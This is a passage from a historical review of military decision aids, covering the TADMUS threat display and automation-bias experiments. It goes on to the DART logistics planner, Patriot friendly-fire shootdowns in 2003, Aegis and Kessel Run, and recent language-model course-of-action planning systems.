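The TADMUS display was meant to do both. Its designers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. The display used data the ship already had and showed them as pictures where possible. Each time an officer selected an aircraft, one panel replayed its path on a plot of altitude against distance, which also showed the range of the aircraft's weapons and the ship's own. Another panel showed the actions required by the ship's orders, when to take them,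 and which ones the crew had already taken. The version that Morrison and colleagues describe also had an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

A panel called "basis for assessment" addressed the danger of a mistaken first impression. An officer could choose to interpret a contact as a threat, a non-threat or unknown. The panel then listed the evidence for and against that interpretation, what evidence was missing, and what the officer would have to assume to accept it. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might require assuming that it carried a weapon, and the captain could then send a friendly aircraft to look.

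If *Vincennes* had carried such a panel, it would have shown a good deal of evidence that Flight 655 was a threat, including the military airfield, the approach towards the ship and the radio silence. It would have shown the steady climb and the position inside an airway as evidence against. But it would also have counted the stray F-14 code as evidence of a threat, because it could not detect that the reply had come from somewhere else.

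The display was also less neutral than its designers' aim suggests, because it computed its own threat assessment and ranked the contacts by priority. Officers who tried it asked to be able to override both the assessment and the ranking.

### Eight teams with and without the display

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version with eight expert Navy teams in a simulator in San Diego. Each team played four peacekeeping scenarios crowded with ambiguous contacts, for a total of 32 runs. Teams used their usual displays alone in two scenarios and added the prototype in the other two. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

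During each run, the researchers paused to ask the officers which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent specialists. Teams with the prototype identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft had become obvious by then. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They spent less time passing basic data to one another and had less need to ask again about an aircraft's speed, altitude or identity.

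The display made no difference to how often teams warned aircraft or pointed a missile radar at them. Some of the specialists argued that these counts were a poor measure, since a captain with a clear picture might sensibly avoid a provocative step. That may be right, but the researchers could have used the same reasoning to count almost any result as a success.

Officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 on average, and thought the evidence panel would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft. The experiment did not establish this, because the researchers lacked the resources to test the panels separately and reported no count of mistaken attacks. More timely defence helps against the kind of attack that hit *Stark*, but it does not address the mistake made aboard *Vincennes*, whose crew acted in time but shot down an airliner.

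The design was based on feature matching, but officers in the trial disliked a panel on which the computer did the matching for them. Its coloured squares showed how closely a contact's behaviour fitted the template of a known threat. The officers did not use the panel as intended, and the designers dropped it. The officers may have preferred to see the aircraft's behaviour and do the matching themselves.

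In the programme's last experiment, the Navy combined the display with training. Johnston, Paris and Smith described the plan in June 1999 in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. Eight six-person teams of officers from the Navy's surface warfare school would use the display after about five and a half hours of training in decisions and teamwork, and eight other teams would have neither. If the first group did better, the comparison would not show whether the display or the training was responsible. Five teams that had used the display without the training in 1998 provided a partial check.

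### When the aid is wrong

While the TADMUS trials tested whether good information helps, Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and their colleagues studied what happens when an aid makes a mistake. They divided automation bias into omission errors, in which a person misses something the aid did not announce, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

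*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button as their aircraft passed points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into the red. Half of them also had a computer aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them what to do. There were 100 events over about 67 minutes. The aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

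Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when the true figure was 94. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to make more errors.

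The aid still improved the students' overall scores, a result that accounts of automation bias often leave out:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Users gave about 11 more correct responses with the aid on the events it handled well, and about 6 fewer on the twelve where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having if all mistakes were equally serious, but it did more harm than good if a mistake on one of those twelve was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary one. In air defence the ratio could be far higher, because each correct label on a routine contact may save the crew some effort, but one wrong label can lead them to shoot down an airliner.

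Experienced pilots did no better when a warning system falsely announced an engine fire during simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, but later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In a study by other researchers, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists.

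### Accountability and a second pair of eyes

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested whether making people accountable for their decisions would help, using professional pilots of highly automated aircraft. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, were more likely to check the automation. A sense of responsibility may make people careful, or careful people may just be more likely to describe themselves as responsible.

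The first result matters to military organisations because they rely heavily on formal accountability. A captain's legal responsibility for the ship might not make anyone check a screen. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, later raised the worry that an aid can itself weaken its user's sense of responsibility, which agrees with what Skitka's students reported.

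Helmreich had recommended to Congress that several people verify the information. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The pairs did no better than the students working alone.

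The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Some participants were told they could check the aid, others were told they must, and others were taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with each of the aid's instructions. Neither the prompt nor the order to check made a difference. Participants who had learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. None of these measures reduced omission errors, a result Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in the published version.

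Nisbett's faith in training was therefore partly justified, though even the best-trained group followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions. The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to question. When the aid gives no warning, their only protection is to keep watching everything, which is the work the aid was supposed to remove.

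The result for pairs may not apply to all pairs, because the second student was busy with arithmetic and looked at the same screen as the first. A colleague with separate information and no other duties might do better. But Commander Carlson of USS *Sides* was in roughly that position, and he deferred to the other ship.

### From students to commanders

The students had no expertise, little at stake and a task that consisted of pressing buttons. Their gauges were also never wrong. A warship's crew has no such guarantee, so it may be right to follow a computer over an instrument that could be faulty. The experiments therefore don't show how often a commander will accept bad advice.

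The studies do show that people often fail to look at a reliable source in front of them, even after a warning that the aid makes mistakes. Inexperience alone cannot explain this, because the airline pilots did it too. The officer beside Captain Rogers did much the same, although he was relying on people rather than a machine.

Pilots also see the warning and the engine instruments themselves, whereas a commander usually hears advice from staff officers who have already interpreted it. Those officers may catch an error, or they may repeat it with more confidence than the machine's output indicated. An experiment with two students at one screen cannot reproduce this. A staff with hours to plan also has time to argue about the advice, which an experiment with a ten-second alarm does not allow.

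TADMUS used experienced naval officers but was not designed to test how they would respond to a misleading display. Mosier and Skitka did plant errors, but they tested students and airline pilots. Most experiments that give cadets and officers wrong advice on military problems date from the 2020s.

### What reached the ships

TADMUS produced working methods for training crews. One of them, which teaches a team to review its own mistakes after an exercise, went into a separate programme for instructors aboard ships. The display made slower progress toward use. In the experiment that Johnston and colleagues planned in 1999, it still ran on its own computers beside the simulator, and the two sets of software could not exchange data. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher later used further studies of Navy practice to write guidelines for a threat display, so the research continued to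 inform designs after the programme ended.

Eight years after Admiral Crowe's recommendation on altitude trend, Morrison and colleagues described the arrow as unique to their prototype and wrote that officers using conventional systems still had to infer the trend.

Pew's point about timing had even less effect. A 2010 National Research Council report, cited in *Machine Failing*, found that users' participation in the Pentagon's software projects was often "too little and too late". In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy's review found that designers tended to add automation without considering how it would affect operators trained on older equipment.

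## 1991–2003: A logistics planner and the Patriot missile system go to war

In 1999 the Navy's threat display was still running beside a simulator, but two other systems of the period were used in war. DART, a planning program, scheduled transport for the American deployment to the Gulf in 1990–91, and its admirers said it had repaid thirty years of research spending. The Army's Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen.

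### Moving an army to Saudi Arabia

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States built up forces in Saudi Arabia under Operation Desert Shield until the fighting began in January 1991. Planners had to decide the order in which units, vehicles, ammunition and food would travel, and which ports, ships and aircraft to use. To help them, DARPA funded the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), a program that contractors built just before and during the operation.

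DART started from a file that the armed forces call time-phased force and deployment data, which lists what has to move, from where, to where and by when. The program loaded this list into a database with information about the available transport, then ran a simulator called RAPIDSIM to estimate how the movement would go. The planner could look at the results, use an editor to change a unit's details or its transport plan, and run the simulation again. Another editor let the planner treat several ports as one.

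Suppose nine ships carrying a brigade reach a port on the same day. The port can unload two ships a day, and the commander wants the brigade ashore within three days. The simulator calculates that unloading will finish on the fifth day, and the planner decides what to do about the delay. If the planner sends three of the ships to another port that can unload one a day, both ports will finish on the third day. The planner could also accept the delay and have the ammunition unloaded first.

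Anyone could do this sum for nine ships, but a real deployment has thousands of items competing for the same ports and aircraft, and moving one may delay others. The simulator also depends on accurate data. If the port can in fact unload only one ship a day, the schedule will be wrong, but someone at the port can correct that figure, and the staff usually have time to ask.

### Built in wartime

DART's developers worked directly with military planners, as FRESH's developers had at the Pearl Harbor test bed. Engineers from BBN, SRA and MITRE wrote DART's final specification, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), almost two years after the build-up ended. In a waterfall project, the developers would have had to settle the specification before writing the program.

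The war also removed obstacles. In the interview *Victor Reis* (DARPA, 2007), the agency's director at the time recalled that in wartime "all the bureaucratic interface just falls away instantly". After an American missile hit an American vehicle, the Pentagon asked DARPA for a way to mark some 20,000 vehicles as friendly. The agency designed, tested and produced an infrared beacon in ten days. The Inspector General then investigated a complaint that it had bypassed normal contracting procedures. DART's speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast a similar project would move in peacetime, even with willing users.

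### Did DART repay thirty years of research?

The claim appears in the summary of the US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), which states that DART "reportedly more than offset" all the money that ARPA, as DARPA was then called, had put into artificial intelligence over 30 years. The summary gives no dollar figure or calculation for the saving and does not name the source of the report. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) cited the assessment but dropped the word "reportedly" and made a larger claim, that DART had repaid all the US government's investment in the field.

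The Defense Department spent about $125 million a year on AI research from 1989 to 1994, or roughly $750 million in six years, according to the Commerce Department's assessment. Not all of that was ARPA's money, and spending in the early decades was far lower. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* reports that one MIT project in the 1960s spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. For the claim to be true, DART would probably still have had to save several hundred million dollars, and perhaps more than a billion, in a single deployment. Tate's version would require an even larger saving, because other agencies paid for about a sixth of federal AI research.

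Moving an army overseas costs enough that such a saving is conceivable. Demonstrating it would require an estimate of what the same movement would have cost with older planning methods, which neither source provides. It is also unclear how much of any saving to credit to AI research, since DART consisted largely of a database, editing tools and a simulator.

Both sources had reasons to welcome the claim. The assessment warned against cuts in military funding for AI research, and Tate was introducing the results of a $66 million planning programme that counted DART as its first demonstration. DART was evidently useful in the deployment, but the thirty-year claim rests on an unnamed source and nobody has shown that it is true.

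The assessment gives a more convincing example, the Automated Airload Planning System, which arranged cargo inside aircraft to keep them balanced. The system cut the time needed to produce or change a load plan from about a week to about an hour, a figure that at least compares the same job with and without the program.

### A missile-defence computer among friendly aircraft

The Army brought Patriot into service in January 1984, mainly to shoot down aircraft. In semi-automatic mode the computer picks out threats and a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers where the rules for automatic mode had come from and being told that they were adapted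 from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles.

Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost everything on its radar would be hostile. Patriot covered lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also flew. Its rules were brittle there, and the operators had few ways to adjust them other than turning off automatic mode. At first, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

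In the Gulf War of 1991, the Army used an upgraded Patriot against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. Crews switched to automatic mode because people could not keep up with each step of an intercept. There were anecdotal reports that Patriots had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. The number of Scuds that Patriots stopped is still disputed, but Hawley writes that the Army came home very pleased with the system and began to trust it too much.

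Patriot's worst failure in that war came in the last days of the fighting, when it failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot computer had been running for so long that a timing error had made its tracking inaccurate. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but according to *Machine Failing* they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

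In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers of automatic mode. The Army then staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training. By 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

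### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed its two crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot uses location, speed, electronic emissions and the reply to a friend-or-foe query to classify what its radar detects. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed a battery to shoot at one in self-defence. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for these missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault, and the Army had not included it in operator training.

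The friend-or-foe query is a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and it is meant to prevent such mistakes. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, found that this equipment had worked poorly both in Iraq and in training exercises. The crew could not safely treat a missing reply as proof that an aircraft was hostile. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British inquiry.

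Accounts differ on whether a person approved the shot. The news site Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a misidentified target. Hawley writes that the batteries were in automatic mode during the later F/A-18 shootdown, so if Kahn and colleagues are right, the Tornado shootdown is more likely to be one of the semi-automatic cases. The British description of a crew deciding whether to fire also fits semi-automatic mode better. In either mode, the crew had little information beyond the computer's classification.

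Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. This time the pilot had mistaken the Patriot for an enemy, partly because the battery had locked on to the F-16. Patriots locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly near them.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before a battery fired any missile. They left the batteries' computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* describes how Patriot radars close together can produce such "ghost tracks" when they follow the same aircraft.

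The officer directing the battalion's fire gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the computers were still in automatic mode, the commanders' safeguard made this an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The missile, a PAC-3, used its own seeker as it neared the target. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

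An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they were firing at an aircraft.

### Eleven engagements or twelve?

Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, about 18 per cent. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12, or 25 per cent. Neither source explains the difference, but the larger total most likely includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot never fired. The other nine engagements would then be the same in both counts. Breaking Defense describes the 11 as launches, which supports this reading.

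The total of 11 is better for judging how often a Patriot shot hit the wrong target. A measure of the danger to friendly aircraft should include the F-16, but also all the flights that Patriots tracked without incident, so neither percentage shows how likely a friendly pilot was to be shot down.

### What the crews could control

Michael Vane, the Army general responsible for air-defence training, asked in 2004 how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, whose laboratory investigated the question, thinks it unrealistic to expect this of anyone. People monitor a machine poorly when nothing happens for hours, and they take longer to understand a situation they have not been controlling. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Pentagon required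 "positive human control" of such weapons, but officials often considered it enough to have someone sitting at the console.

The conclusion also applies to semi-automatic mode. If operators have learned to approve whatever the computer identifies, their approval delays the shot without adding judgement. Skitka's students often followed a faulty aid despite having accurate gauges, and Patriot crews had no friend-or-foe reading as reliable as those gauges.

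Before the war, the Army had told crews to trust the system and had trained them largely through rote drills. An operator could pass by following the steps correctly, without ever having to question a false identification. Hawley wanted training built on difficult cases that would teach crews when the computer was likely to be wrong. But he admits that he is no longer sure what adequate training would be, which makes it hard to know when a crew's supervision of the system is more than a formality.

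The Defense Science Board blamed a chain of human and machine failures. Kahn and colleagues summarise its review as finding that Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software did not suit its mission in Iraq. The board recommended giving operators more control over firing, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough to fix the friend-or-foe equipment. Without better information from that equipment, operators with more control would still have little basis for overruling the computer.

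After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval for each engagement. This reduced the danger to aircraft, but approval can take longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. No more missiles came after the change. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and had them practise handling incidents like those in Iraq. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

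### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The Navy had similar automation in Aegis, the combat system aboard *Vincennes*. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how an organisation's rules can encourage or discourage automation bias:

| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | Three sets of rules that the crew can switch on separately | One automatic identification mode |
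| Advice on firing | The computer identifies threats and people fire | The computer identifies and ranks threats and people fire |
| Automatic firing | The computer fires at threats within set limits unless a person stops it | The same |

The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster. The Navy had several sailors help identify an aircraft even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and its training stressed their responsibility for the result. A 1991 Navy manual warned that friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty and told crews to have other aircraft investigate a contact that did not reply.

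But the Navy's approach, which gave people more to do, did not always give them a better rule for deciding. Under the same manual, a crew that was short of time and received no correct reply had to assume the contact was an enemy. Airliners cannot send that reply, so a crew could distrust the machine, follow the manual and still fire on an airliner.

The Navy and the Army may have used Aegis and Patriot differently partly because the systems' designs differed. Kahn and colleagues consider the two systems similar enough to attribute the difference in use mainly to the services. But Aegis crews could turn on one set of identification rules without the others, while Hawley's main complaint about Patriot was that its automatic mode was nearly all or nothing. The Navy's preference for human decisions was probably easier to follow with a system that let crews automate only part of the work.

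The accident record cannot show which approach was safer. There were too few accidents to compare rates, and they happened under different conditions. *Vincennes* was in a surface battle in 1988, while Patriot units in 2003 were defending against ballistic missiles. Kahn and colleagues also repeat the mistaken claim that Aegis had identified Flight 655 as civilian, which exaggerates the contrast between a correct machine and a distrustful crew.

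### Complexity, organisation or late feedback

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems are bound to have "normal accidents" because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and trouble in one part spreads before anyone can understand it. The F/A-18 shootdown fits this description well, since it resulted from a combination of a false radar track, launchers on standby, computers in automatic mode, an ambiguous order and a missile that found another target. The Tornado shootdown fits less well, because testers had already seen Patriot confuse aircraft with missiles.

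Hawley nevertheless calls both shootdowns normal accidents. He thinks specialists can predict what kinds of mistakes such systems will make, but not when or how often. An investigator later told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong, which supports this view. But if the Army could have known which mistakes to expect, it could have made them less frequent, even if it could never have prevented them all.

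Other researchers have studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few accidents. People in these organisations stay wary, learn from small failures and let those who know most make urgent decisions. Hawley finds little of this in Patriot units, partly because the Army moves soldiers to other jobs before they become proficient.

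In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time and unreliable friend-or-foe information. His argument is convincing for the Tornado but less so for the F/A-18, because an officer who understood what "ready" would do in automatic mode could have given a different order or switched the batteries out of that mode.

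Ding's own explanation starts years earlier, with how the armed forces buy software. Under the waterfall method, users test software late in its development, and Ding argues that this can cause accidents in three ways. Developers may build confusing controls, they may miss dangers that users would have noticed, and by the time users report a problem, it may cost too much to fix. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions affecting safety came at the concept stage.

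In 1985 Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, received a contract to modernise the system's software, and it used the waterfall method. Hawley told Ding that one of the system's early interfaces was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army had already spent the money, so it gave the interface to soldiers anyway.

Late feedback can't fully explain what happened in 2003. By then the Army had used Patriot for almost twenty years, including in a war, and had test results, reports of close calls and Hawley's warning. Ding can reply that the friend-or-foe equipment had become expensive to redesign, which may explain why Raytheon and the Army left it faulty. But the Army could have lengthened training or changed the default mode without rewriting the software. Research on high-reliability organisations, which emphasises learning from near misses, better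 explains why it did neither.

The collision of USS *John S. McCain* in 2017 had a similar mixture of causes. The destroyer's new steering system used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and the Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists. The ship's captain was used to running the system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. That mode removed safeguards and let crew members in different parts of the ship take control of the steering. Investigators also found that the crew was tired and poorly trained. After the accident, crews across the fleet told the Navy they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

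Ding does not reject the other two theories. In Ding's account, poor development can produce the complicated systems that Perrow described and leave even a careful organisation little room to correct them. This explanation is more persuasive than treating late feedback as a separate cause of each accident.

### The Kabul airlift

Ding contrasts these accidents with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, as the Taliban took over Afghanistan. The US Air Force scheduled arrivals and departures at the city's airport with software from Kessel Run, its in-house developer. Over 17 days, the military directed 2,627 flights and evacuated more than 120,000 people. At one point the operation used half of the Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft.

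The software began to fail intermittently when there were more flights than its developers had designed it to handle. Kessel Run's engineers made several repairs within 12 hours, testing the changes on a separate copy of the system while liaison officers passed on what users needed. They could do this because they had developed the program in short cycles with its users. Kessel Run had replaced a modernisation project awarded to Lockheed Martin in 2006. Even ten years after the Air Force set its requirements, that project had involved users little.

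The airlift shows that this way of working can produce quick repairs under pressure, but it provides weaker evidence about accidents. A scheduling error might have sent an aircraft off without a tanker to refuel it, forcing it to land in a country that would not accept its passengers. Such an error would have been serious, but the staff had more chances to catch it than a Patriot crew had to recognise a Tornado. Ding acknowledges this difference and adds that one mission cannot prove safety over years of use and that the approach may not suit nuclear command systems.

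The choice of cases also limits the argument. Ding deliberately chose accidents that supporters of the other theories often cite, which makes the comparison with those theories fairer. But all three accidents involved waterfall development and the only success involved early feedback, so the study includes no waterfall system that worked safely and no system that failed despite close work with users. All four cases are American, partly because Ding needed access to records and people to interview.

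Kessel Run succeeded, but its users were scheduling flights, while the crews in the three accidents were steering a ship or deciding whether to fire. Kessel Run differed from the accidents in both task and development method, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Comparing DART with Patriot has the same weakness. A better test would follow one weapon system before and after a change in how its software was developed. The Navy may eventually make this possible, because it is moving Aegis towards continuous updates.

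### Conditions for safe use

DART's planners had time to check a schedule, change it and run it again. A Patriot crew can sometimes abort a missile in flight, but only if they realise within seconds that something is wrong. These differences in the time to check a decision and the chance to reverse it probably mattered more than how advanced the software was, and they also apply to the Kabul software and FRESH.

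A narrow task also helped, but only where conditions matched the designers' assumptions. Patriot's automatic mode had the narrow task of recognising an incoming threat and shooting it down. The rules for doing this suited Safeguard because few friendly objects would have been flying where it was meant to fight. Over Iraq, Patriot had to do the same job among allied aircraft, and it could not reliably read some of their friend-or-foe replies. DART dealt mainly with American units and transport, and the planners could find out more about these by asking.

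None of this proves that DART's schedules were the best available, and some tasks cannot meet these conditions. Hawley still supports automatic fire against a large missile attack, because crews could be overwhelmed if they insisted on approving every shot. For such cases he wants crews who know the system's weaknesses and developers who test it early with expert users. Commanders in Iraq tried to create more time by putting the launchers on standby, but this did not help an officer who did not realise what making the launchers ready would do.

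## 2023–2026: Large models that draft courses of action

DART estimated how a deployment would go. In the late 2000s DARPA wanted to do the same for a battle, in which an enemy works against the plan. *Beyond Chess*, an account by the USC Information Sciences Institute, one of the contractors, describes the programme, called Deep Green. A commander would sketch a plan and talk it through. The software would infer his intent, generate options for every side, estimate how likely different futures were and warn when the plan was going wrong, so that he could "see the future". The name alluded to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Paul Cohen, who led part of the work, pointed out that battle differs from chess, where pieces stand still between moves and both players see the whole board. When his team tried its software on a computer game, the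 commander still had to predict what his opponents would do and enter it himself.

Nearly twenty years later the Army still had no such tool in service. Corbett (2026) writes in *AGAMOTTO*, a U.S. Army Cyber Institute paper, that current command systems give commanders no way to explore courses of action by simulation during live operations.

The Army's programme, Future Combat Systems, began in the late 1990s and was meant to link vehicles, robots and soldiers in one network. Its slogan was "see first, understand first, act first". RAND reviewed it in 2012 and largely considered it a failure, partly because of overly ambitious schedules and shifting goals. The command software also had trouble automatically merging reports into a single picture of the battlefield.

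### An old hope and a new technology

Reynolds (2022), in *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding*, treats such programmes as revivals of one hope, that computers will let commanders see more and decide faster. The earliest general he cites as sharing it is William Westmoreland, who predicted in 1969 that automation would keep commanders aware of the "entire battlefield panorama". Strategic Computing and Future Combat Systems followed, and then Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's current effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services. Officials presented each programme as an answer to new threats and made the same promise. Reynolds doubts that faster decisions win wars sooner. He also notes that armies deceive each other, which may leave a commander who relies on software more confused than before.

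Four months before the release of ChatGPT, Reynolds already granted that the technology had advanced a good deal since Strategic Computing. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents built on language models suit command better than earlier AI because they can turn a statement of intent into tasks, then keep gathering data until they reach the goal.

A series of disappointments is a good reason to distrust promises, but it doesn't show that a particular tool will fail. To judge whether it will, we need to know why earlier tools failed. Better software can remove only some of the causes. It might have merged the Army's reports, but it would not have stopped officials from changing the goals.

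### From an order to a recommended plan

*COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024), which the Army Research Laboratory published early that year, describes a planning program built on GPT-4 Turbo. The commander entered the mission as text and images, the program added excerpts from military doctrine to the prompt, and the model returned candidate courses of action within seconds. The commander could ask for changes before approving one. Goecks tested the plans in a militarised version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, and compared the results with those of a human expert and of programs that had learned the game by trial and error. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, but later designs follow much the same planning sequence.

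A 2026 design shows how much more developers now want to automate. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose it for the South Korean armed forces, and have not tested it as a whole. It has five steps:

1. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the assigned tasks, their purpose and any tasks they imply. An order to take a hill, for example, may imply securing the road to it.
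2. Other models combine maps, weather, images and reports into a picture of the ground and the enemy. They first place enemy units where the enemy's doctrine would put them, then adjust the positions to the terrain and to actual sightings. Solid lines mark units that somebody has seen, and dashed lines mark estimates.
3. The system combines possible routes, enemy positions and available forces into several candidate plans.
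4. A wargame plays each candidate against the enemy's most likely plan and estimates the chance of success and the losses.
5. The system recommends one candidate and explains in which phases it gains or loses an advantage. The commander decides.

Some developers send the wargame's results back to the planner. In *IFPV* (2026), language-model agents draft a plan within limits on space and resources, and a detailed simulation tests the plan and returns measurements to the agents as feedback. The Pentagon has been buying a similar system. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes Thunderforge, a prototype by Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril that is meant to draft operations plans and orders and war-game the courses of action in them.

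If the library of doctrine is too large for a prompt, the software has to find the relevant passages first, a step called retrieval. This step can fail even when the language model works well. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) reports a small trial in which three Brazilian fighter pilots rated three models' answers to five questions. On a question about the weaknesses of a tactic called Fighting Wing, every pilot gave every model's answer 3 out of 5. Since changing the model made no difference, the likely cause of these scores was the retrieved text.

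### Which of the old obstacles are gone

A language model can use doctrine as written in the manual, so nobody has to rewrite it by hand as thousands of rules. This removes much of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck that held back the Pilot's Associate. Vocabulary is also no longer the serious limit it was for the language programs of the 1980s.

Adapting a system to a new subject also now takes much less time. Sherwood estimated that adapting FRESH from one American fleet to another would take at least nine months. In 2025 software teams built working prototypes for unfamiliar Air Force tasks in two weeks, although a prototype is much less complete than an installed system. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) reports that AI tools before language models struggled to produce sufficiently complex or adaptable training scenarios. Its system divides the work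 of writing an operations order among several language-model agents, and has drafted the section on how units will move.

Westinghouse's technicians kept tips in their back pockets that nobody had put in a manual, and a model given only manuals will miss such knowledge too. The South Korean design also places unseen enemy units by doctrine, so it will be least accurate when the enemy has abandoned doctrine. Park and colleagues warn that a mistaken forecast of the enemy's plan can ruin the friendly plan based on it. A language model also can't correct a database that lists the wrong radar for a ship unless another record reveals the mistake.

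### How far a simulator can check a plan

When a model can draft a plan in seconds, checking the plan takes longer than drafting it. Park and colleagues consider today's rule-based wargames too simple for checking these plans, and want to replace them with a model trained on doctrine, past battles and the plans that officers judged best. Such a model might be more realistic, but it would have learned from much the same material as the model that drafts the plans, so a gap in that material could lead both to make the same mistake.

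Corbett's prototype, AGAMOTTO, uses reinforcement learning rather than a language model. The software tries actions in a simulation and learns from a score. Two squads of about ten soldiers fight in a digital copy of a mock village at Fort Irwin, California. The simulation is heavily simplified, with no vehicles, artillery, aircraft or weather. The squad moves in a fixed formation and can't send anyone ahead to scout. Corbett requires an answer within six hours, because small units often have only hours to plan. Earlier programs of this kind trained for hours, days or weeks.

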